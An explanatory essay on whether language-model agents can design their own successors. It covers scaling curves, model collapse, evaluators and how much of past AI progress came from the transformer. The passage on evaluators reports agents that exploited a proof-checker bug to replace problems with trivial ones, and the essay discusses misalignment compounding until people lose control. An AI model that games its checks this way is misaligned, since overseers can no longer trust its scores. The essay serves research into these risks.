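# Whether LLM agents can design their own successors

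## What designing a successor would involve

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor, which is in turn better at building the next one. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but for most of that time no machine could attempt any part of it. Software agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt several parts. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, these agents write most of the new code and run experiments that researchers specify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. The company says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

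Researchers disagree about whether today's methods can produce LLM agents that design their own successors. One view, the new-theory argument, is that language models cannot keep improving themselves without a new theoretical understanding of how learning works, which neither more computing power nor tuning existing methods will provide. Judging this view requires knowing what designing a successor involves.

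### From text predictor to agent

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of these in pretraining, when the network works through a very large body of text and predicts each next token, typically a word or part of a word. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. A network that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. After each batch of text, an update rule shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

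Post-training comes next. Developers fine-tune the network on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and an update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. It is less clear how much of the model's final ability comes from post-training. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses this view to argue for tracking loss. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, observes that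 the later stages have begun to match and even overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. A designer of successors would therefore have to be good at both pretraining and post-training.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a model running in a loop in which it observes the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a file, sees the result, and repeats until some condition stops it. The harness is the software that makes this loop possible. It holds the instructions, tools, memory, search procedures and checks around the model. Because the harness is ordinary code and text, an agent can edit it.

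### The layers an agent could change

Someone who wants a better agent can intervene at several depths, and the depth determines how much of the work reaches the next model.

| Layer | Example of a change | What the next model inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A better way to search files or check finished work | Nothing in its weights; the new software can run around it |
| Systems code | A training program that runs twice as fast on the same chips | No new ability, only a saving to spend on a larger run |
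| Data | Better filtering of web text, or new practice problems with checked answers | Whatever its weights absorb from the data |
| Training algorithm | A new objective, or a new rule for updating the weights | A different way of learning from the same data |
| Learning paradigm | A replacement for next-word prediction with a transformer | Perhaps none of the old weights, though data and tests may carry over |

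Developers call the whole specification for a model its training recipe, which covers the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and the settings. The settings include hyperparameters, which are numbers the training algorithm takes as given, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Adjusting a hyperparameter doesn't change the algorithm. Both this and a modest change to the transformer's layout change the recipe within the same paradigm.

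A "successor" can be a newly trained model or a changed agent built around the same model. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts the second as recursive self-design, because much of an agent's performance depends on its harness (its tools, its memory and the way it organises its work), while the underlying model is often frozen. This definition is reasonable, but it makes recursive self-improvement much easier to claim. An agent that rewrites its harness a hundred times still uses the model it started with, so whatever that model cannot understand may limit every version.

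Changes to the harness can indirectly change a model's weights. If a better harness helps an agent produce better solutions, developers can train the next model on those solutions. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero searched for better moves than its network would have picked alone, trained the network on the results, and searched again with the improved network. It reached superhuman play this way with its basic design unchanged.

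Training data also matters more than its reputation suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They expressed the gains as compute multipliers, where a multiplier of ten means the same capability for a tenth of the training compute. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7. The ratio may not hold at the frontier, because the runs used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, and the benchmarks were fairly easy. Still, an agent that could only improve training data would be working on a large part of the problem.

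### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic case for recursive self-improvement (RSI) in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The essay *Technological Singularity* reprints the passage, including a condition that later retellings often omit. Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

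That condition is why the question matters outside computer science. Anthropic warns that the occasional misalignment of today's models, meaning behaviour that their developers don't intend, could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. If successors need ideas that only people can supply, people can inspect the process and stop it when they supply those ideas. Otherwise, that safeguard doesn't exist, and oversight has to be in place before models can design their successors without people.

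Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human designer, so it doesn't show whether systems below that level can reach it. Its premise that such a machine can design a better one also doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be, or whether the gains would shrink from one generation to the next.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that designing such a machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and not just bigger machines. He expected machines to design the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. The oldest statement of the intelligence explosion therefore already contains a version of the new-theory argument, applied to the part of the work that people would do.

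### Help, a better successor, and a loop

Reports of AI "improving itself" can describe very different achievements.

Accounts of AI designing its successors often describe AI that helps researchers by writing code, tuning settings and running experiments, which speeds up development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that greater AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. A laboratory could hand over nearly all of its programming to AI and still depend on people for every decision about what to build.

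Judging whether an AI system has produced a better successor requires an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark, another model or a person. Agents can exploit flaws in an evaluator. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that allowed it to replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A self-improving system that used that checker to select its successors would have favoured agents that exploited the bug.

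RSI requires, beyond a better successor, that the successor be a better designer. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)).

X(k) is whatever is being revised at round k, such as a model or a harness. Φ(k) is the feedback, and I(k) is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. If the improver stays the same, the process is repeated optimisation, however much X improves. It becomes recursive when the improver improves too. Liu and colleagues stress that improving X does not guarantee a better improver. An agent may become much better at repairing software without getting better at judging which change to its own training would help.

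Progress can level off even if every successor improves on its parent. If the first successor is 20% better by some agreed measure, the next 10% better, and each later gain half the one before, the total improvement will approach a limit of about 46%. With a steady 20% gain per generation, the tenth successor would be about six times as good as the original. If the percentage gain rose with each generation, growth would be faster than exponential, which is what people usually mean by an explosion. Nobody yet has the data to say which pattern would hold, and Genewein and colleagues list the search for "recursive improvement scaling laws" as unfinished work.

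Any of these patterns can run with or without people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a property of the whole research system, including the human researchers who may remain inside it. In that model, gains can compound quickly even with a good deal of human work, provided that people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A fully automated process, meanwhile, can make no progress because its outputs fail evaluation. Evidence about whether agents can do without people is therefore weak evidence about whether their gains compound, and vice versa.

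### What more compute buys

The simplest way to make a better successor is to run the same recipe with more computing power, on a larger network and more data. This is brute-force scaling, and its effect on pretraining loss is regular enough to write down:

L(C) = L0 + aC^(-b).

L is the loss and C is the compute. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never perfectly predictable. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to smaller training runs, and b sets how quickly the loss approaches L0.

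With illustrative values of L0 = 1.7, a = 1 and b = 0.1, and compute measured in units of some starting budget, the loss at that budget is 2.70. Ten times the compute lowers it to 2.49, a hundred times to 2.33 and a thousand times to 2.20. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.21, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.13, although each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor, L0, takes about a thousand times the compute. Published fits are similar. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects several and finds exponents near 0.05 when researchers fit the loss as a plain power of compute, with no floor. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

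The curve can be used to predict the loss of a larger model. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers fitted a formula of this shape to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the curve summarizes experiments within some range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem. It also describes a fixed recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits a separate curve, with its own constants, for each architecture it tests. Scaling moves a developer along one curve, while a better recipe moves the developer to a different curve. If the new curve has a larger b, the advantage grows as compute increases.

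Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or tenfold roughly every 20 months, while algorithmic improvements have added another factor of three to six a year. Progress therefore need not slow when returns diminish on one curve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A small fall in loss also need not mean a small gain in ability, because it is not known how loss relates to the skills a researcher needs.

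### The new-theory argument, claim by claim

The strongest form of the argument makes three claims: agents today only optimise within frameworks that people gave them, a sustained series of better successors needs new frameworks, and more scale will not give agents the ability to create them. A framework here is something as basic as a training objective or a learning paradigm. The conclusion depends on all three claims. Even if it holds, people could supply the occasional new framework and leave the rest to agents. Anthropic expects compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires good research taste, the skill of choosing which problems to pursue and which results to trust.

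**Agents today only optimise within frameworks that people gave them.** Anthropic gives this claim some support, despite its commercial interest in presenting Claude as capable. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal. The better-known successes of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two DeepMind systems, also fit the claim. In both systems, a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. They have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions, but people chose the problems and wrote the scorers.

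To count against the claim, an agent would have to change something basic about how a model learns, in a way that neither its instructions nor the published literature had laid out. The new method would then have to beat a carefully tuned version of the standard one on a held-out evaluation, which the agent could not see or optimise against while it worked, and keep its advantage in larger models. A better learning rate would not be enough, because the claim predicts that kind of improvement. A fair test also has to specify in advance which parts of the recipe count, because defenders of the claim could dismiss almost any discovery as optimisation within a framework by describing the framework broadly enough ("it was still gradient descent").

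**A sustained series of better successors needs new frameworks.** The scaling curve is one reason. The other is that refining a framework gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that sustaining Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If refining a given AI framework follows the same course, each successor will have less left to improve.

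Genewein and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that when the researchers are programs, multiplying their number by 18 may take hours or weeks rather than decades. But this applies only to the thinking. Experiments still use compute, and more artificial researchers would be competing for it. A long run of successors would settle the matter if each were a better model and a better designer than the last, the gains did not shrink, and nothing changed except data, settings and modest variations on the transformer. Weaker evidence for the same side would be a finding that such refinements had supplied most of the progress so far.

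The argument's emphasis on theory is also weakest here. Even if new frameworks are necessary, they might come from trial and error and be explained only later, or never. Genewein and colleagues concede that the leading mathematical theory of ideal intelligence has not been the main driver of modern AI, and think that practical superintelligence may arrive before the theory is complete. An agent that stumbled on a better paradigm by running a million experiments would have the new framework it needed without any new understanding.

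**More scale will not give agents the ability to create new frameworks.** Besides a proposed mathematical limit on learning from one's own output, the main support for this claim is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Human text contains finished concepts, such as force and causality, that people extracted from the world by slow trial and error. A model trained on that text may acquire the concepts without the ability to create them. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as many words as today's, but all from science before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. More compute would make it better at predicting pre-Newtonian text.

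In the thought experiment, a model confined to that text would also lack the later observations that led physicists to relativity, so its failure could reflect missing data as easily as missing ability. The barrier should also be lower for AI research than for physics, because an agent can test an idea about learning on a computer without waiting for a telescope or a chemical reaction. And models already learn from more than human writing, since reinforcement learning trains them on the outcomes of their own attempts.

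A sharper test would be to train models of increasing size on text from before a known advance in machine learning, give them the means to run experiments, and see whether the larger ones find the advance more often. If the success rate rose steadily with size, that would be strong evidence against the claim. So would a series of ordinary models, each larger than the last but otherwise similar, that became steadily better at proposing basic changes to training that later proved useful. Anthropic considers something like this plausible and suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, a skill that models lacked for a time and then acquired.

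## The information-theoretic argument against learning from one's own output

A proposed mathematical limit on learning from one's own output would explain why more scale might not give agents new frameworks. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) present it in *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, starting from Good's requirement that improvement must increase the capacity to improve further. They conclude that a model that writes its successor's training text does not meet this requirement unless something other than the model's own output determines which changes count as improvements.

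### Why imitation has no direction

Let Q be the probabilities that a model gives to possible texts, and R the probabilities that its successor gives them. If developers train the successor only to predict text sampled from the old model, its expected loss is

H(Q, R) = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the old model's output, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q and is zero only when they match. The successor with the lowest possible loss is therefore an exact copy of the old model.

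Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%. A successor trained on the old model's answers has an expected loss of 0.61 if it copies these probabilities, 0.76 if it gives Canberra 90%, and 0.69 if it gives Canberra 50%. Training therefore pushes the successor towards 70% from either side, even though 90% would be more accurate. More compute would only make the copy more exact. Random errors in training do move a real successor away from its predecessor, but nothing steers those errors towards Canberra.

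Selecting among the outputs changes the result. If developers discard the less likely answer before training, the successor will say Canberra every time, with no outside help. Chen and colleagues describe a similar method, which improved a model's programming by fine-tuning it on its own samples after adjusting the sampling and cutting off unlikely tokens. No test or teacher checked the samples. So self-generated data can help, at least for a while. But the same procedure would make a model that leaned towards Sydney say Sydney every time. Tan and colleagues found that using a model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning reinforced its most confident mistakes. It is still unclear how far a model can improve without a verifier.

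### What the data-processing inequality rules out

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a more general limit. It applies to three quantities in a chain X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y. In that case,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Processing Y cannot produce more information about X than Y already contains. If X is a fact about the world and Y is a trained model, then a successor trained only on Y's text cannot contain more information about X than Y does. For example, if the model's training data gave no clue to the size of last week's harvest in Kenya, later generations trained this way would have no information about it either.

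The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so it does not imply that information must be lost at each step. It also stops applying in this form once Z has another source of information about X, such as a measurement or a database.

The inequality also does not limit discoveries that need calculation rather than new facts. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero could find better moves by computation alone. An answer that logic already settles has no uncertainty in the technical sense, so its mutual information with anything is zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Much of AI research consists of such questions. For example, an agent that has a training program and a body of text already has everything that determines whether a new update rule would lower the loss on that text, and it can find out by running the program.

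Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction between the information in data and the part that a finite search can reach. They illustrate it with 48 hidden rules that each generate a binary sequence. Their predictors saw the first 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A search over candidate rules became more accurate as the researchers allowed longer rules. At the largest budget, averaging the candidates that fitted the data gave 75% accuracy, while a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits managed 54%, close to guessing. The comparison is uneven because the search used a catalogue of the kinds of rule that generated the sequences, and the transformer had no such knowledge. But the search did predict better with more computation on the same data, which the inequality allows.

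### How much outside data a loop needs

Few real training loops are completely closed. Zenil and colleagues model a partly open one by giving weight α_t at step t to a fixed outside distribution P, such as human writing, and the remaining weight to the current model's output, Q_t. If the successor fits this mixture exactly, then

Q_(t+1) − P = (1 − α_t)(Q_t − P).

Each step multiplies the remaining error by (1 − α_t). The share of the initial error left after t steps is therefore the product

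β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_(t−1)).

| Weight on outside data, α_t | Error left after 20 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 12% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(t+2) | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t+2)² | 52% | 50% | 50% |

With α_t = 1/(t+2), the weights on outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but so does the error, because the fraction of it left after t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(t+1). With α_t = 1/(t+2)², outside data still arrive at every step, but the weights add up to only about 0.64, and half the original error remains. As long as no single step uses outside data alone, the error shrinks to zero if and only if the sum of the weights is infinite.

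The share of outside data can shrink while its amount grows. If the training set at step t has (t+2)² examples, a weight of 1/(t+2) means that about t+2 of them come from outside, so the number grows by about one each generation. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still falls to zero on this schedule when each successor learns from a random sample instead of fitting the mixture exactly.

But even in the favourable cases, the model only converges on P. If P is human writing, the final successor reproduces it accurately but does not improve on it. The calculation shows when a loop can avoid decay, but to surpass its sources, a loop also needs a way to select better outputs, which no choice of α_t provides.

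### Model collapse

When successors learn from finite samples of their predecessors' output, rare content disappears. Suppose an expression has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each draw. The chance that it never appears in 1,000 draws is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor that copies the observed frequencies will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it from that successor's text. Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse.

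Zenil and colleagues calculate how fast diversity falls in a simple case. They measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, which is 1 − Σq_i² when the outputs have probabilities q_i. If each generation learns the frequencies in N draws from the previous one, its expected diversity is (1 − 1/N) times the previous value. With 1,000 draws per generation, expected diversity falls to about 37% of its initial value after 1,000 generations and to less than 1% after 5,000. Eventually a single output, determined by chance, has all the probability.

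Shumailov and colleagues reported collapse in trained models in *Nature* in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, models that learned repeatedly from their own output lost the rare parts of the original distribution and degenerated. Keeping real data changes the result because a lost expression can return. Even if the current model gives the expression a probability of zero, the next training mixture gives it α_t times its probability in the outside data. Developers can also add synthetic text to their existing data instead of replacing that data, which removes the assumption behind the simple calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be closed. Nobody has established how little outside data is enough.

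### How the claim narrowed

The January 2026 version of the paper made the much stronger claim that collapse follows if the share of outside data falls towards zero. The reasoning was that a smaller share corrects errors more weakly, so they eventually accumulate like the steps of a random walk. The schedule α_t = 1/(t+2) is a counterexample, which Zenil and colleagues now present themselves. They have also withdrawn a claim that a preference for short programs lets a learner escape the data-processing inequality. Such a preference can direct a search towards likely explanations, but it adds no information about the world.

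The treatment of reinforcement learning also changed. In the earlier version, learning from a verifier avoided collapse only where a formal, executable environment supplied the truth, which excluded most of language, reasoning and physical reality. Zenil and colleagues now accept games, trusted benchmarks, proof checkers and physical experiments as sources of correction. They have dropped the claim that every self-training system collapses and now argue only that a system does not improve just by matching its own output.

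Zenil and colleagues call the missing ingredient symbolic model synthesis: building explicit structures, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing what follows from them. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a system might write the program "list the even numbers", use it to predict that 10 comes next, and check the prediction. A transformer would qualify without a separate symbolic component if it wrote executable models, tested them with tools and revised them after failures. Zenil and colleagues say that frontier developers already use such hybrid methods, and they give the models Fable and Astra as examples.

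These changes make the argument easier to defend but much less of an obstacle. The paper is still subtitled "The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", but a coding agent that writes a program and runs it against a trusted test already does a version of that synthesis. The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still presents the stronger claim as an impossibility result, so readers may encounter a version of the argument that Zenil and colleagues have since corrected.

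### Twenty-six models as digit predictors

Zenil and colleagues also report measurements on real language models to address whether next-word prediction approximates Solomonoff induction, as some researchers have proposed. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but if ordinary training already came close, language models would have a nearly ideal way of learning from data, and there would be less need for a new theory of learning.

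The test uses a small, computable stand-in for this ideal, a weighted average of 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. If a predictor has a weight of 0.10 in such an average, the average gives every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the predictor gives it. The average's total loss can therefore exceed the predictor's by at most log2(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits. For the comparison, the researchers chose the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a predictor that does little more than count how often each digit has appeared.

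They then treated 26 model checkpoints, or saved versions, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters as predictors of the next digit. Every model trailed the counting method by more than 3.32 bits on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means that the model gave the sequence about a hundred-billionth of the probability that counting gave it. When the researchers followed six models for 256 digits, the three that had started closest to the bound stopped falling further behind, but the other three did not.

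Model size had no reliable effect. One family moved closer to the ideal as its models grew, another moved further from it, and adding a space after each digit changed the pattern. Training models to follow instructions or to reason made little difference in the two cases that isolated its effect.

This is good evidence that these models, used in this way, are not close to ideal learners, but much weaker evidence about whether agents can design successors. No model in the test trained on its own output. Each measurement took only the probabilities for the next digit, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason first. The researchers also had to discard the probability a model gave to anything except the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one checkpoint. An agent whose model failed the test could still write a short program that counts digits and use that program's predictions.

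### From outside data to the evaluator

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision, which allows for outside verifiers. The paper distinguishes between text that a model generates from its own parameters and data that it obtains by running code, calling tools or acting in a simulator. The argument about closed loops applies only to self-generated text that nothing outside the model filters. An agent that trains small models and measures their loss on held-out text is getting outside correction.

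Zenil and colleagues show how much such correction can matter in an experiment with hidden rules like those described above. A program started with eight bits of a sequence and added one bit in each of 14 cycles. When it added its own best guess each time, it ended with 54% accuracy on later bits and identified the true rule in only 2% of cases. When it received the true value of a randomly chosen bit each time, accuracy rose to 99% and it identified the rule in 87.5% of cases. When it could request the bit on which its leading candidate rules disagreed most, it identified the rule every time. In all three conditions, its guesses perfectly fitted the bits it had accumulated, so checking for internal consistency would not have revealed that the program was making no progress when it learned from its own output.

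The verifier in this experiment was unusually helpful because it revealed parts of the right answer and never made a mistake. An agent that tests a new training algorithm gets a noisy score on tasks that only partly represent what its developers want. The quality of the evaluator, rather than the supply of outside data, then limits what such an agent can learn.

In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers rank highest because they accept only valid steps, although Genewein and colleagues found that agents can exploit bugs in them. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks ranks second. It is useful, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, such as a language model that grades another's work, rank lower, and a model's own confidence ranks last. One study in the survey found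 that learned judges agree with people about 80% of the time but tend to favour longer answers and their own answers. Another found that optimising hard against a learned reward first raises true quality and then lowers it.

The strongest self-improvement in the survey comes from systems with evaluators near the top of this ranking. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It may also partly reflect that improvements in mathematics are much easier to prove than improvements in judgement. The Mirror Loop study, which they also describe, gives more direct evidence. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount they changed in each round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made the revisions larger again.

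Using another model as the judge may not solve the problem if both models make the same mistakes. Among the 26 checkpoints, departures from the reference programs were more strongly correlated between models from the same family (0.47) than between models from different families (0.29). Zenil and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing an earlier result, so they treat it as exploratory.

Much of the work of building a successor gets execution feedback, since code either runs or crashes and every training run ends with a loss value, but research taste gets no such feedback. In SoundnessBench, a test that Chen and colleagues describe, models judge 1,099 research proposals drawn from conference submissions that reviewers had scored for soundness. All twelve frontier models tended to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues also point to a failure that a better judge of proposals would not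 fix, in which a loop with an honest, accurate evaluator can keep improving its answers to a question that is no longer worth asking.

Agents can sometimes detect a bad evaluator. A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without people, found that its internal measure was reaching record highs while its external score stayed flat. It then treated a high internal measure as evidence against a change. Without the external score, it would have had nothing to compare the internal measure with.

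### The introspection threshold

A rival account attributes the limit to what a system knows about itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s studied how machines might reproduce. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. His self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself on a tape. It copied the description for its offspring, then followed it as instructions for building the offspring.

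Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for recursive self-improvement. To cross it, a system must be able to model its own workings, run that model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens, and change itself accordingly. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that programs with access to their own source code can exist. For any computable transformation f of programs, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited time, evaluates the result and modifies the program. The theorem then implies that there is a program that does all this to itself.

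The existence of such a program does not show that language models need to work like it, and Zhang and colleagues offer the threshold as a conjecture. They conclude from a review of experiments that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning they can monitor some of their own behaviour but lack full access to their workings. They regard model collapse as a separate obstacle that could affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

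The conjecture applies better to an agent that edits itself than to one that trains a successor from scratch. The proof that complete self-modification requires a self-description applies to a self-contained program that can change any part of itself. An agent that trains a new model needs data, compute and a good recipe, but may not need to understand its own weights. People have built very capable language models without the deeper understanding of brains or thought that I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to require.

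Zhang and colleagues accept that actual gains would still depend on how the system evaluates its changes, so the threshold would be a limit in addition to the evaluator problem. Experiments could help separate the two limits. If a stalled agent starts improving again when researchers give it a better test but no new access to its own workings, the evaluator was the limit. If better tests make no difference but access to its own weights and computations does, that would support the introspection threshold.

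## Rare inventions and steady refinement in past AI progress

An agent with a reliable evaluator can still run out of things to improve, and according to the new-theory argument it will, because refining a paradigm yields less and less until someone finds a new one. The history of language models is a partial test of this prediction. They have improved greatly since Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all still use it.

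### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, researchers mostly built language models from recurrent networks, and the most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each one. Information about early words often fades over many updates. The steps also have to happen in order, which makes poor use of chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once.

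A transformer connects tokens directly, through a calculation called attention. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query q_i with the key k_j of each token up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d).

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum runs over the same tokens. Token i then receives the average of the values, weighted by w_ij. In the sentence "The cup would not fit in the box because it was too wide", the word "it" can give most of its weight to "cup", however many words separate them. During training, the network can compute these averages for every token in a passage at the same time.

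The transformer kept much of the older method. Transformers still predict the next token, and an update rule still adjusts their weights to lower the loss. Attention was already a few years old and had been added to recurrent networks for translation. The Google researchers were also working on translation, and they supported their design with test scores rather than a new theory of learning. The transformer is therefore good evidence that new paradigms matter, but not that they have to come from theory.

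The new design also let developers use far more compute. Patel and Han, who concluded from their experiments that most of the pretraining gains since 2019 came from better data, think that research on models has mattered mainly because it made this greater use of compute possible. As models grow, the updates to their weights can become too large or too small, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Researchers have removed such obstacles one at a time. They changed how networks rescale their internal numbers, built "mixture-of-experts" models that use only part of the network for each token, and rewrote the attention calculation to run faster on existing chips. Transformers could not have reached their present size without such work, though none of it was a new paradigm.

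### Why an invention can be worth more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured how much compute the transformer saves over the LSTM. They trained small models of both kinds, none with more than 29 million parameters, and compared the compute that each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's compute multiplier varied with scale.

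This happens when two scaling curves have different slopes. Suppose that the loss above its floor falls as a₁C^(−b₁) with the old architecture and as a₂C^(−b₂) with the new one. If the new architecture matches the old one with only C/f of the compute, then

f = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂).

When b₁ and b₂ are equal, the multiplier f is the same at every scale. With illustrative values of b₁ = 0.08 and b₂ = 0.10, f grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it about four times as large. If the two architectures broke even at 10^18 operations, the new one would need 2.5 times as much compute to match the old one at 10^16 operations, but only a sixteenth as much to match it at 10^24.

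Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and added estimates for other changes since 2012. The shares in the table use logarithms because the multipliers multiply together.

| Change | Compute multiplier at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
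| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second-largest gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice was based on experiments with small models and on a way of counting parameters that distorted the fitted curves. An agent that ran more careful scaling experiments could make a similar correction without inventing a new paradigm.

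Most of the familiar refinements to the transformer each saved less than a factor of two in training compute, and their gains overlapped. On a small model, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times.

The transformer's share is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 230 published models, credited it with a multiplier of only about seven. That was 20% of the algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress, though the paper noted that the figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the 72% estimate extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude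 of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, but when they varied the difference between the exponents by 25%, the two largest changes still supplied most of the gain.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without any new ideas, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like the steady invention of new algorithms may therefore be the growing benefit of one old invention, the transformer, as models get larger.

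### Dividing recent progress between compute and algorithms

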